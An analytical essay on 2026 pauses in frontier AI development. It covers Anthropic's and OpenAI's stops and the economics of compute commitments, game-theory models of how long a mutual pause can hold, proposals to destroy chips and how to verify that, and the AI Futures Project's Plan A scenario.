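### Whether one stop led to another

OpenAI's disclosure contributed to Anthropic's summer pause by prompting the search that uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. But Anthropic was reacting to a danger it shared with OpenAI. It didn't present its pause as a response to OpenAI's, or make either pause conditional on the other.

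Several people at the companies wanted a more deliberate approach. Some of Anthropic's senior leaders and many of its employees signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, calling for greater coordination on the pace of development. In September Amodei set out a plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He was concerned that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. After the Hugging Face attack, he also feared that a more capable group of agents with similar faults could do catastrophic damage within 6 to 12 months. He thought even one or two extra years before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment.

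The plan has three steps. First, each leading developer would admit embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its rivals did. Developers in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes this cooperation difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and none of the three steps requires anyone to give up chips.

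Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with the call for pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk of xAI replied, "Dario is right," but committed to nothing, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Meta considered an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. OpenAI therefore matched a promise of access for evaluators, which is useful for verification, but did not match a stop in training.

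New models also kept coming out. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause, and two more models on 9 November, during its own delay. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post noted that OpenAI had lost about as much time to safety problems that autumn as Anthropic would lose to its delay. This may have made the delay less risky for Anthropic, though Amodei gave other reasons for delaying.

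Anthropic's willingness to stop alone has limits. It once promised to pause training if its models became too capable for it to control, but it rolled that promise back in February, as Axios noted in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi interprets the share filing to mean that Anthropic will admit evaluators but won't otherwise slow down unless the whole industry does. The six-week delay is an exception, and Amodei called it very substantial because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, even with six weeks of no progress, Anthropic would make nearly 1.8 times the previous year's progress over a full year.

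The pauses did not visibly slow the buildup either. In the filing that disclosed the delay, Anthropic also revealed plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute and to set up its own data centres (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). By 10 November, its purchase and lease obligations stood at $900.9 billion, mostly for computing and running to 2045 (EconoTimes, *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). The two figures may cover different things, so the difference does not show how much Anthropic added in those weeks. Musk's xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

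### Why the chips stay in use

A developer that stops training can usually earn money from the chips it frees. Anthropic treats its compute as one pool for all its work and says customers want more than it can supply, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). In the first half of 2026, it spent $2.38 billion on compute to serve paying customers and earned $16.29 billion in revenue, almost $7 for every dollar spent on that compute. It spent at least another $5.93 billion on training, research and internal use. Moving all of that to customers would have given it about 3.5 times as much compute to serve them. Prices would probably have fallen, but Anthropic would still have had a strong reason to keep the chips running.

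Idling the chips would save developers little, because they owe much of the money whether or not they use the chips. An early draft of Anthropic's IPO filing put its expected spending at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of that (roughly $414 billion) was non-cancellable or payable regardless of use, according to Reuters figures in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). Some of the equipment is on five-year leases.

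These contracts work much like debt, because the payments stay fixed even if income falls. Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. Anthropic owes $70.7 billion for the 12 months from the end of September 2026, slightly more than four quarters of revenue at the third quarter's $16.8 billion. A long pause that drove customers to a rival could leave it unable to cover those payments from revenue.

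Contracts also delay the effect of a decision to stop buying. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so chips it had already ordered could keep arriving for more than a year after it stopped ordering.

Anthropic has also promised to bring new electricity generation online and to pay for all the grid upgrades needed to connect its data centres. A developer can't recover much of the money spent on these by switching chips off. Anthropic has promised to use less power when demand on the grid peaks, which suggests that it can temporarily turn down some of its computing without giving up any chips.

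Even if a developer gave up its chips, somebody else would probably use them. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, so the owners could rent them to someone else, even a direct competitor, as SpaceXAI did with Colossus 1.

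## How long a mutual pause can hold while compute grows

The pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, but a pause between rival states might have to last years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a three-year pause between two countries that keep adding chips. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that the pause gets harder to sustain every month, even if neither country cheats and the gap between their best models stays the same.

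### A leader, a follower and a growing stock of chips

In the model, one country leads and the other follows. Both stop improving their models, but their compute keeps growing:

K(t) = K₀ × exp(g × t)

K₀ is the compute at the start of the pause, t is the number of months since then, and g is the monthly growth rate. In the main example, g is about 0.116, so compute doubles every six months. A country that starts with 1 million H100-equivalents has 16 million after two years.

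If the follower secretly breaks the pause, its capability B rises each month by

dB/dt = a × exp(γ × t) × 10^B + δ × (L − B)

Everything before the plus sign is the follower's own research. The rest is diffusion, which is knowledge the follower gets from the leader, for example by adopting the leader's algorithms or training on the outputs of the leader's models.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the main example |
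|---|---|---|
| L | The leader's capability, from 0 (AI that automates machine-learning engineering) to 1 (AI that surpasses human scientists in every field) | 0 throughout the pause |
| B | The follower's capability on the same scale | −0.058 at the start |
| a | Speed of the follower's own research at t = 0 and B = 0 | 0.0016 a month |
| γ | Growth rate of research capacity | 0.058 a month, or a doubling every year |
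| 10^B | Effect of better models on the speed of research | 0.87 at the start, 1 at catch-up |
| δ | Share of the gap that diffusion closes each month | 10.6% |

Research capacity grows half as fast as compute because Gan assumes diminishing returns: four times the compute only doubles the speed of research.

Several of Gan's inputs come from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of policy proposals by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that also wrote Plan A, a scenario for a US-Chinese agreement. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if US developers halted. Gan uses six months for the lead and 12 months for the catch-up time. Catching up takes longer than the lead because diffusion slows as the gap closes, when the follower has little left to copy and has to rely on its own research.

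This is also why extra chips matter so much. The gap is about 58 thousandths of a capability point. A follower that breaks out at the start gains 1.4 thousandths a month from its own research and 6.2 from diffusion. If it waits until month 24, it still gains 6.2 from diffusion, because the gap hasn't changed, but it gains 5.6 from its own research. It starts only about 55% faster, but near the end of the catch-up, when diffusion has nearly stopped, it moves several times as fast as it would have if it had broken out at the start. Catching up takes 12 months after a breakout at the start, 8.61 months after one at month 12, and 5.74 months after one at month 24.

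The leader has less time to respond to a breakout as the pause goes on. An inspection system that takes ten months to detect a breakout would be good enough at the start of the pause, but by month 12 the follower would overtake the leader before the system detected the breakout.

### What each country will pay for monitoring

A shorter window needs better monitoring, which costs money. Gan models this as a simple game in which each country decides whether to join the pause and then whether to keep to it.

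The payoffs depend on whether a country survives, who controls advanced AI, and what development costs. Survival is worth 1 and full control another 4. If both countries pause, each runs a 10% risk of catastrophe, expects half the control and has development costs of 0.2, so it gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. The same calculation gives each country 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks out while the other keeps waiting, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6.

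Monitoring has an intensity m, the average number of findings a month that it would produce against a cheat. The chance that it finds nothing during a window of w months is exp(−m × w). If it does find the breakout in time, the other country restarts and both end up racing. The restart is credible because racing pays 1.0 and waiting only 0.6. Cheating therefore doesn't pay as long as

2.5 ≥ 3.2 × exp(−m × w) + 1.0 × (1 − exp(−m × w))

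which works out at m ≥ 0.383 / w. This is the deterrence condition, and halving the window doubles the monitoring it requires.

The participation condition sets an upper limit on m. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m, and cooperation yields only 1.5 more than racing, so neither country will accept more than 1.5 / 27 = 0.0556 findings a month. Both conditions can hold only if the window is at least 0.383 / 0.0556 = 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window.

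| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country | Left of the 1.5 gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

Catch-up time reaches the critical value at month 18.9. After that, monitoring could still deter a breakout, but both countries would lose more from the monitoring than they gain from the pause. Even before then, the two could end up racing, since a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too.

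Halving the cost of monitoring extends cooperation to month 31.8. By that point the scheduled restart would come before a breakout could succeed, so the game no longer applies. Doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme after a finding, cooperation lasts only until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. If the follower matches the leader's safety research, and inspectors can confirm it, cooperation lasts until month 25.5 because the pause is safer and both countries have more to lose by ending it.

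In this game, a country that cheats faces only a 32% chance of discovery in time, which is just enough to make cheating unattractive on average. The IAEA's standard for the most sensitive nuclear material starts at a 90% chance of detection. Meeting that standard in Gan's first month would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it gains from the pause. Governments that insisted on nuclear standards of detection would therefore need either much cheaper monitoring or a much larger gain from the pause.

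### Rivals that are closer together

A follower with as much compute as the leader, but still six months behind, would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so the two could not agree to pause unless monitoring became cheaper. If monitoring cost half as much, the critical window would fall to 3.45 months and an agreement could start.

When countries have equal models, one that cheats is ahead from the first day. Gan therefore asks how long a lead would have to be to decide the contest. If six months of full-speed progress is enough, no agreement is possible. If it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. If a country has to get from automated engineering to AI that surpasses every scientist, cooperation can last until month 22.8.

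The main example assumes a weak follower, whose own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed. With Gan's diminishing returns, that speed takes only 1.7% of the leader's compute. China has about a seventh as much compute as the United States, which would support research at nearly 40% of the leader's speed. Its true share may be higher, because Epoch AI's estimates of Chinese-owned chips leave out smuggled chips and the foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies rent. In two of Gan's other cases, the follower's speed is 27% and 42% of the leader's, and cooperation ends at months 8.0 and 2.5 respectively. If China used its chips as effectively as the United States, cooperation would end between those two dates.

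The main example looks too pessimistic because it assumes such fast growth in compute. It has compute doubling every six months, or quadrupling every year, which is roughly what OpenAI did in 2024 and 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity grows 2.6-fold a year. The leading developers can outgrow the world only while others hold most of the chips. As their share rises, Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on total chip production. With 2.6-fold growth in the follower's equation and everything else unchanged, the catch-up time at month 24 is about 7.8 months, still above the critical window.

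A pause might also slow chip purchases. Gan assumes compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the countries agree, but acknowledges that a pause could change the incentive to invest. Countries that can't train new models have less reason to buy chips, although demand for inference would remain and chips already on order would keep arriving.

### If compute stops growing, or falls

Gan doesn't solve the case where both sides freeze their compute. In the closest case solved, the growth of the follower's research capacity is halved, which raises its initial catch-up time from 12 months to 13.3. If compute instead grows faster, doubling every three months, cooperation ends at month 10.9. The proof that the window must eventually close requires research capacity to keep growing.

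The effect of a freeze follows from the equation. With γ at zero, the term exp(γ × t) equals 1 at every date, so a breakout at month 24 is no faster than one at the start. If the small effect of 10^B is ignored, catch-up time is

T = ln(1 + δ × G / a) / δ

where G is the gap between the two countries. A cut in compute lowers a. The figures below, apart from those in the top row, are derivations from Gan's equation and inputs, not results from the paper. They include the effect of 10^B and assume that four times the compute doubles the speed of research.

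| What happens to the follower's compute | Catch-up time, breakout at the start | Catch-up time, breakout at month 24 |
|---|---|---|
| It doubles every six months (Gan's example) | 12 months | 5.7 months |
| No new chips from the start | 15 months | 15 months |
| Half destroyed at the start, no new chips | 18 months | 18 months |
| 90% destroyed at the start, no new chips | 24 months | 24 months |
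| It grows until month 24, then no new chips | 12 months | 6.6 months |
| It grows until month 24, then half destroyed and no new chips | 12 months | 8.3 months |

Freezing compute early limits the follower more than cutting it later. By month 24 the follower has 16 times its original compute, so destroying half would still leave it with eight times the original. To return to a catch-up time of 12 months at that point, it would have to destroy about 85% of its chips and buy no more. An agreement that paused training first and left the chips for later negotiations would make those negotiations much harder.

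Destroying chips has a limited effect on a follower that learns mostly from the leader. Each halving of the follower's compute adds only about three months to its catch-up time, because diffusion continues. Better security would also help. In Gan's results, halving the rate of diffusion raises the catch-up time at the start from 12 months to 14.9, even with compute still growing.

Compute cuts matter more between equal countries, which have nothing to copy from each other. In Gan's model, two equal countries can't agree to a pause while compute grows if six months of full-speed progress is decisive. With compute frozen, the same equation gives a window of about 7.2 months at every date, just above the critical 6.89 months. If both countries also halved their compute, the window would be about 10 months. Reducing chips could therefore make an agreement possible between countries that otherwise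 couldn't start one.

K in these equations is the compute a cheater could use after a breakout, including chips that the owner has moved to inference or switched off but could quickly bring back. The AI Futures Project calls unused compute "dry tinder" and warns that it could drive very fast progress once an agreement ends.

Even a complete freeze on chips would probably only slow the decline. Engineers could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently, as the AI Futures Project expects even under a rule that reserves all compute for customers. Some safety research would also produce methods that improve capability, and the group thinks regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research. Gan assumes that safety research adds nothing to capability. A freeze would also slow safety research that needs a lot of compute. Gan's model leaves this out because it assumes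 that safety research gets no faster as the total stock of compute grows.

### How much weight the dates can bear

Month 18.9 is not a reliable date for planning a treaty. Gan presents the dates as the output of a scenario with chosen inputs, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is equally arbitrary and covers only resources. A government would also worry about what inspectors could learn, a concern that has blocked arms control agreements before.

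The risks in the game are lower than those in the scenario it is based on. In the scenario, a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, and a completed 36-month pause does so 2.3% of the time. At those risks, the leader wouldn't restart after discovering a breakout, because joining a race would be too dangerous. The follower would know this and have no reason to comply. The leader's threat to restart becomes credible after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race more survivable, and cooperation then lasts only until month 10.4. If the scenario is much less dangerous, with a 25% risk at full speed, the countries gain so little from pausing that cooperation ends almost immediately.

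The most questionable assumption is that a country loses as soon as its rival overtakes it. In Gan's simulation, a follower that breaks out at the start passes the waiting leader after 12 months, but the leader restarts on schedule at month 36 and still reaches the top of the capability scale first, at month 39.6. The breakout would be decisive only if the follower could turn its temporary lead into something lasting, such as a military advantage. If the goal is to reach the top first, the follower gains little by cheating, and the leader could tolerate a much shorter window.

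The benefit of the pause depends on a similar assumption. Gan finds that a 24-month mutual pause cuts the risk of catastrophe to 7% if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other's programme, but the risk is 79% if it can't.

The direction of the result is much more certain than the date. If a follower does any research of its own, more compute shortens the time it needs to catch up with a leader that stands still, however much the governments value control. How much time is enough, and what would be lost by using it, are still open questions.

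### A game without a stock of chips

Two other economists, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), reach a more hopeful conclusion in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, partly because their model doesn't include compute. They study two firms that can each develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a full race) and change speed at any time. A firm's capability is the sum of its past progress, so it can stop growing but never fall. Safety improves at a fixed speed s, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. When the more capable firm's capability exceeds safety, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits for good. The risk continues during a pause until safety catches up.

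A firm's profit rises by α for each unit of its own capability and falls by a smaller amount, β, for each unit of its rival's. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing as an effective hazard. This is the constant risk of disaster per unit of time that would make an endless race from the safety threshold worth as much as it is under the actual risk, which may rise. Three outcomes are possible.

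| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − s) × (α − β) | Racing only |
| Between (1 − s) × (α − β) and (1 − s) × α | Both racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − s) × α | Pacing only |

Firms that race together gain 1 − s more capability per unit of time than firms that keep pace with safety, and each unit of joint progress raises profits by α − β. If the hazard is smaller than the resulting gain in profit, both firms do better by racing, even if they could agree to slow down. A firm that slows down while its rival races gives up α for each unit of capability it forgoes, so slowing down alone is justified only at a much higher hazard.

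In the middle region, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example from the paper, α is 2, β is 1 and s is 0.5, so the effective hazard of 0.9 falls between the cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. Both firms would be better off pacing. But a leader that slows down until its rival catches up, and then finds that the rival keeps racing, earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races from the start. Faster safety progress, higher risk and more patient firms all favour pacing. Even in the pacing-only region, a leader that is already far ahead of safety may keep racing because waiting for safety to catch up would take too long.

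Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) find a similar middle region in their preprint *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, which models a simpler game where two states choose once between racing and pausing. When both states are worried enough about losing control of AI, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same. Like Gan, Roussel and colleagues find that agreement is hardest when the rivals are close together.

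Fudenberg and Koh also consider hidden progress, where a model earns money, creates risk and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm releases it after a fixed lag. A firm that cheats can race throughout the lag and keep the lead it builds. Hidden progress makes no difference in the racing-only region, where pacing is impossible anyway, or in the pacing-only region, where pacing survives any lag. Between these regions, provided the risk never rises above the upper cutoff, firms can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough.

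How quickly firms must learn of each other's progress for a pause to hold depends heavily on the danger. With the example's discount rate of 3 and constant hazard of 0.9, Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives a maximum lag of about 0.61 units of time. With a hazard of 0.6, the maximum is about 0.09, roughly a seventh as long. So firms that see only a moderate risk need to learn of each other's progress much sooner. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. This is a stronger reason for the access that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September than reassuring the public.

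Firms in the model know how far safety has advanced and agree on the hazard. Real developers don't, as Meta showed when it called an industry-wide slowdown unnecessary. A firm that thinks the hazard is below the lower cutoff will race even if its rival, looking at the same AI systems, thinks pacing is the only sensible choice. The modeled firms also care about disaster only because it ends their profits. If they counted the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

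The fixed top speed of 1 matters most for reducing compute. Because of it, a firm coming out of a long pause can develop no faster than before, roughly as if neither firm could add chips. Pacing can therefore last forever in this game, while cooperation in Gan's game eventually breaks down. If the top speed were v instead of 1 and the hazard were constant, the same comparison of profits would put the cutoffs at (v − s) × (α − β) and (v − s) × α. These cutoffs are derived here, not taken from the paper. Both rise with v. In the example with a hazard of 0.9, the firms can sustain pacing at a top speed of 1 but can only race at any top speed above 1.4. With Gan's diminishing returns, doubling the chips raises the top speed to 1.41, so one doubling would be enough to end the pause.

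## Destroying a share of the chips on both sides

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips when AI reaches an agreed level of capability. He did not specify the level or the fraction. He was responding to the common objection that nobody could verify a deal to slow AI down. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, made a related proposal in a post called "Cull the GPUs".

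Greenblatt thinks a well-run comprehensive deal would probably be better than destroying chips, because the parties could keep using them for safety research and ordinary business. The advantage of destruction is that each side can check that the other has done it.

### Checking that a chip is gone

Checking how a developer uses its chips requires monitoring for as long as the agreement lasts and can expose the developer's secrets. To confirm destruction, an inspector matches serial numbers against a declared list and watches the chips go into a shredder. The inspector would first have to run a sample of the chips, because an owner might hand over broken ones or dummies. The inspector's work ends once the chips are shredded, and it reveals how many chips the owner had but nothing about the models that ran on them.

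The agreement would also have to measure the cut by computing performance rather than by the number of chips, because owners would destroy their weakest chips first. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that the world would have about 5 million chips of Nvidia's older Hopper generation and 3.1 million of its newer Blackwell generation by the end of 2025. An owner with that mix could destroy half its chips and lose only 26% of its computing performance.

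### What a wrong count does to a cut

The difficulty moves to the initial count, since nobody can watch the destruction of a chip that its owner hasn't declared. If a party hides a share u of its stock and destroys a share d of the rest, it keeps

(1 − d) × (1 − u) + u

of what it had. An honest party would keep 1 − d, so the cheat has more than the agreement intended by a factor of

1 + u × d / (1 − d)

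The deeper the cut, the more the hidden chips matter.

| Share of declared chips destroyed | Intended remainder | Remainder if 5% is hidden | Excess factor | Most a party could hide without exceeding the intended remainder by over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 52.5% | 1.05 | 10% |
| 75% | 25% | 28.75% | 1.15 | 3.3% |
| 90% | 10% | 14.5% | 1.45 | 1.1% |
| 99% | 1% | 5.95% | 5.95 | 0.1% |

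After a 90% cut, about a third of the cheat's remaining chips would be ones that no inspector knew about.

A suspicious rival could demand a deeper cut to make up for this. A party that has hidden 5% of its chips would have to destroy 94.7% of its declared chips to get down to a tenth of its original stock. An honest party under the same rule would be left with only 5.3% of its chips, so it would have good reason to refuse. If a party has hidden more than 10%, even destroying all its declared chips would not reach the target.

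Small computers outside the big data centres are a minor part of the problem. In 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo says that about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress is in large data centres. If the cuts left out the other 1%, a party would keep 9% more compute after a 90% cut and nearly twice as much after a 99% cut.

### Rivals that start with different amounts

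Under Greenblatt's proposal, each country destroys a fraction of its chips, but the two countries start with different amounts of compute. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* puts the American advantage at roughly 10 to 1, while Epoch AI's figures imply 7 to 1. Suppose a leader has 10 million H100-equivalents and a follower has 1 million.

| Rule | Leader keeps | Follower keeps | Leader keeps if it hid 5% | Follower keeps if it hid 5% |
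|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each destroys 50% | 5 million | 500,000 | 5.25 million | 525,000 |
| Each destroys 90% | 1 million | 100,000 | 1.45 million | 145,000 |
| Each keeps at most 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 | 1 million | 550,000 |
| Each destroys 500,000 | 9.5 million | 500,000 | 9.5 million | 500,000 |

If both sides destroy the same percentage of their chips, the leader keeps its tenfold advantage. With the diminishing returns that Gan assumes, ten times the compute supports research about 3.2 times as fast. An equal ceiling at half the follower's current compute removes this advantage, but it requires the leader to destroy 95% of its compute and the follower 50%. The INF Treaty's ceiling of zero also required the Soviet Union to destroy more missiles than the United States, but those missiles, unlike AI chips, had no commercial use.

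An equal ceiling also makes errors in counting the leader's chips much more serious. If the leader hides 5% of its chips, it ends up with twice as many as the follower, but if the follower hides 5% of its own, it ends up with only 10% more than the leader. The follower would therefore need a much more accurate count of the leader's chips than the leader would need of the follower's.

If each side destroys a fixed amount, inspectors can verify the cut without an initial count, because they only have to measure what is destroyed. But a fixed amount can ruin a small side and barely affect a large one. In the example, it raises the leader's advantage from 10:1 to 19:1.

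### How well outsiders can count

Greenblatt guesses that intelligence agencies in either country could easily estimate the other's chip stock to within 5%, which he considers enough for a minimal version of the deal. He expects neither side to hide chips actively until late, so ordinary business records should exist. Five American companies own most of the world's AI compute, so their records would cover much of the American stock. But China might not trust records written by American companies.

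Estimates of Chinese production are less reliable. One reply to Greenblatt cited estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, from Bloomberg and the research firm SemiAnalysis, that differed by 50%. This is partly because published figures count different things. The Decoder reports that SemiAnalysis projected 805,000 of Huawei's Ascend AI chips for 2025. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that, according to Bloomberg's sources, Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of one model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. That would be roughly double the model's 2025 output, which implies about 300,000 in 2025.

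Epoch AI has since estimated that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025. It puts 910C production at about 610,000 across late 2024 and 2025, around twice what Bloomberg's report implies for 2025 alone. Its 800,000 total nearly matches SemiAnalysis's projection, but the two estimates may not be independent, because Epoch AI relies heavily on published work by industry analysts.

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents, and Nvidia to make 23 million H100-equivalents. Huawei's output would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, or up to 6% at the extremes of the confidence intervals. If Huawei made 50% more than the median estimate, the extra 440,000 H100-equivalents would hardly change the world total, but they would equal more than a fifth of the roughly 2 million that China had at the end of 2025. Greenblatt's 5% therefore looks too optimistic for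 China unless intelligence agencies know far more than the public does.

Unfinished chips need counting too. SemiAnalysis reported that Huawei had stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC. Dies are the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic, and a 910C contains two of them, so the stockpile could have gone into as many as 1.45 million chips that a list of finished chips would have missed. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpiled parts in 2026.

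Sales figures also don't show which chips are ready for use, and Epoch AI leaves out the chip makers' unsold inventory. The count would soon be out of date, because the world's compute increases by 5% in about 19 days at its recent growth rate. The parties would therefore have to stop deliveries during the count or keep reporting them.

### Waiting for chips to wear out

The parties could instead stop making chips and let the existing ones fail. They would need inspectors at the factories but no count of the chips already in use, and owners could keep earning money from the chips they have. Hidden chips would wear out too, though probably more slowly if the owner kept them switched off.

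The drawback is that this could take decades. If 5% of the chips failed each year, half would be left after 13.5 years and a tenth after 45 years. At a failure rate of 20%, these declines would take about 3 and 10 years. Both rates are assumptions, and the usual figures for how long chips last are a poor guide to failure rates. The Institute for Progress found that developers have used each generation of chips to train frontier models for roughly four years. It expects that period to shorten now that Nvidia releases a new generation about once a year.

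Developers stop training on old chips because better ones are available, and the old ones often still work. Trail of Bits' *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) describes ten-year-old server GPUs that are still installed and functional. Amazon's cloud still offered them, though Google's and Microsoft's had dropped them. If production stopped, owners would have no newer chips to switch to and would keep the old ones longer, so attrition would be much slower than the replacement cycle during the buildup suggests.

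During the first few years of a production halt, a party that broke the agreement would still have most of its chips, whereas destroying chips removes them at once. A halt would be more useful for keeping stocks small after the parties had destroyed part of them.

### The loss to everyone else

One objection to Greenblatt's proposal is that destroying GPUs wastes economic value, because even very old ones can do useful civilian work, while surplus warheads contribute almost nothing to an economy. Epoch AI points out that AI compute is also used to rank advertisements, improve search results and serve scientific laboratories.

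Rental prices give a rough idea of the loss. The Institute for Progress uses a median price of $22.58 an hour for a server with eight H200s, each counted as one H100-equivalent. At that price, a million H100-equivalents would earn nearly $25 billion a year if customers rented them all the time. The United States had about 14.4 million at the end of 2025, and destroying half of them would remove about $180 billion worth of computing a year. This estimate ignores the price increase that such a cut would cause.

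Destroying chips can also make AI development less safe. Kokotajlo points out that a good method of aligning AI might need ten times as much compute as the usual one. Developers with plenty of chips could spare the compute, but after a deep cut, using that method might slow their work tenfold.

These are good reasons to prefer an agreement that keeps chips in monitored civilian use, if inspectors can make it work. They don't make destruction harder to verify. The parties could reduce the loss by scrapping their oldest chips, but they would have to scrap more chips to cut performance by the same amount.

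The cost also affects when to destroy chips. In the Plan A scenario, countries keep building data centres and would destroy the new ones only if the deal broke down. By then, the economy would depend on those chips. Kokotajlo accepts that other countries might let one country go ahead with superintelligence rather than destroy the chips, if they thought the outcome would probably be fine. Destroying chips at the start of an agreement avoids this problem because nobody has to carry out a threat later.

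### How fast the chips would come back

If factories kept running, the United States would replace the destroyed chips within months. The table uses the stocks at the end of 2025 and Epoch AI's output estimates for 2026, spread evenly over the year. It assumes that the United States gets 72% of Nvidia's chips, matching its share of the existing stock, that China gets all of Huawei's, and that neither country has any other supply.

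| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Stock before the cut, in H100-equivalents | 14.4 million | 2 million |
| New chips in a year | 16.6 million | 880,000 |
| Time to replace a 50% cut | 5 months | 14 months |
| Time to replace a 90% cut | 9 months | 25 months |

The American replacement times are probably overestimates, since Google and Amazon also have their own chips. At Epoch AI's rough price of $40,000 per Nvidia B300, replacing half the American stock would cost about $127 billion for the chips alone.

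An equal percentage cut would therefore favor the country with higher factory output. Without a cut, the United States would have about 10.8 times as much compute as China a year later. If both countries destroyed half their chips, the ratio would be 12.6, and if both destroyed 90%, it would be nearly 17. China would have little reason to accept equal percentage cuts unless the agreement also limited production.

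China's disadvantage could be larger still. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) expected American firms to make at least 50 times as much computing power as Chinese producers in 2026, whereas Epoch AI's figures for Nvidia and Huawei give a ratio of about 25. Including the other makers on both sides would explain part of the difference, raising Epoch AI's ratio to roughly 30.

Once China's stockpile of high-bandwidth memory is gone, a Chinese rebuild would depend mainly on how much of this memory Chinese factories can make. About a third of the chips that Epoch AI expects from Huawei in 2026 depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Factory capacity for processors is less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026, while Huawei's Ascend chips would need at most 20,000. Imports could speed up the rebuild,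 but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that his company's market share in China had dropped to zero.

A halt in production would have to cover chips still in the factory. Tom's Hardware cites JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend chip takes about eight months from wafer start to finished product, and that TSMC needs about three months for similar technology. At Nvidia's expected rate for 2026, three months of production comes to nearly 6 million H100-equivalents. If the United States destroyed half its stock but the factories finished those chips and it received its usual share, it would recover more than half of what it had destroyed without any new wafers being started.

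## Plan A: declare nearly all compute and keep it running under inspection

Rivals could also leave the factories running and inspect what the chips do. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) presents a year-by-year scenario of this option, which the group offers as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) would arrive in 2030 if developers kept racing, but an agreement between the United States and China delays it to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the aim is to slow a development that might otherwise take a single year so that it takes perhaps a decade.

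Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* calls the plan an arms control deal, in which two countries regulate AI together so that neither has to fear the other racing ahead. The deal would be unusual because it limits how the parties use their chips while the number of chips keeps growing.

### From a deal in 2029 to a restart in 2040

At the start of the scenario, repeated shocks convince the American government that it is losing control of AI, but it fears that China will overtake the United States if it slows American companies. The president therefore proposes joint regulation, and China accepts. Kokotajlo puts the decision in 2028 or 2029, according to Rodriguez and Cox (2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, describes the stages that follow.

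| Date | What happens in the scenario |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The two countries make the deal, then locate existing chips and move them to inspected sites |
| Early 2030s | Companies train stronger models under a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise at the same rate |
| 2035 | Both countries pause at models about as capable as the most brilliant humans |
| 2035–2040 | Huge numbers of these models work on alignment and other problems, inside data centres designed to contain them |
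| 2040 | Humans give aligned AI the final say over dangers such as nuclear weapons, and development restarts |

The last date, for the restart soon after the handover, is the least firm. Astral Codex Ten treats that timing as a convenience of the story and favors waiting until 2100 if the AIs need that long to be sure of their work.

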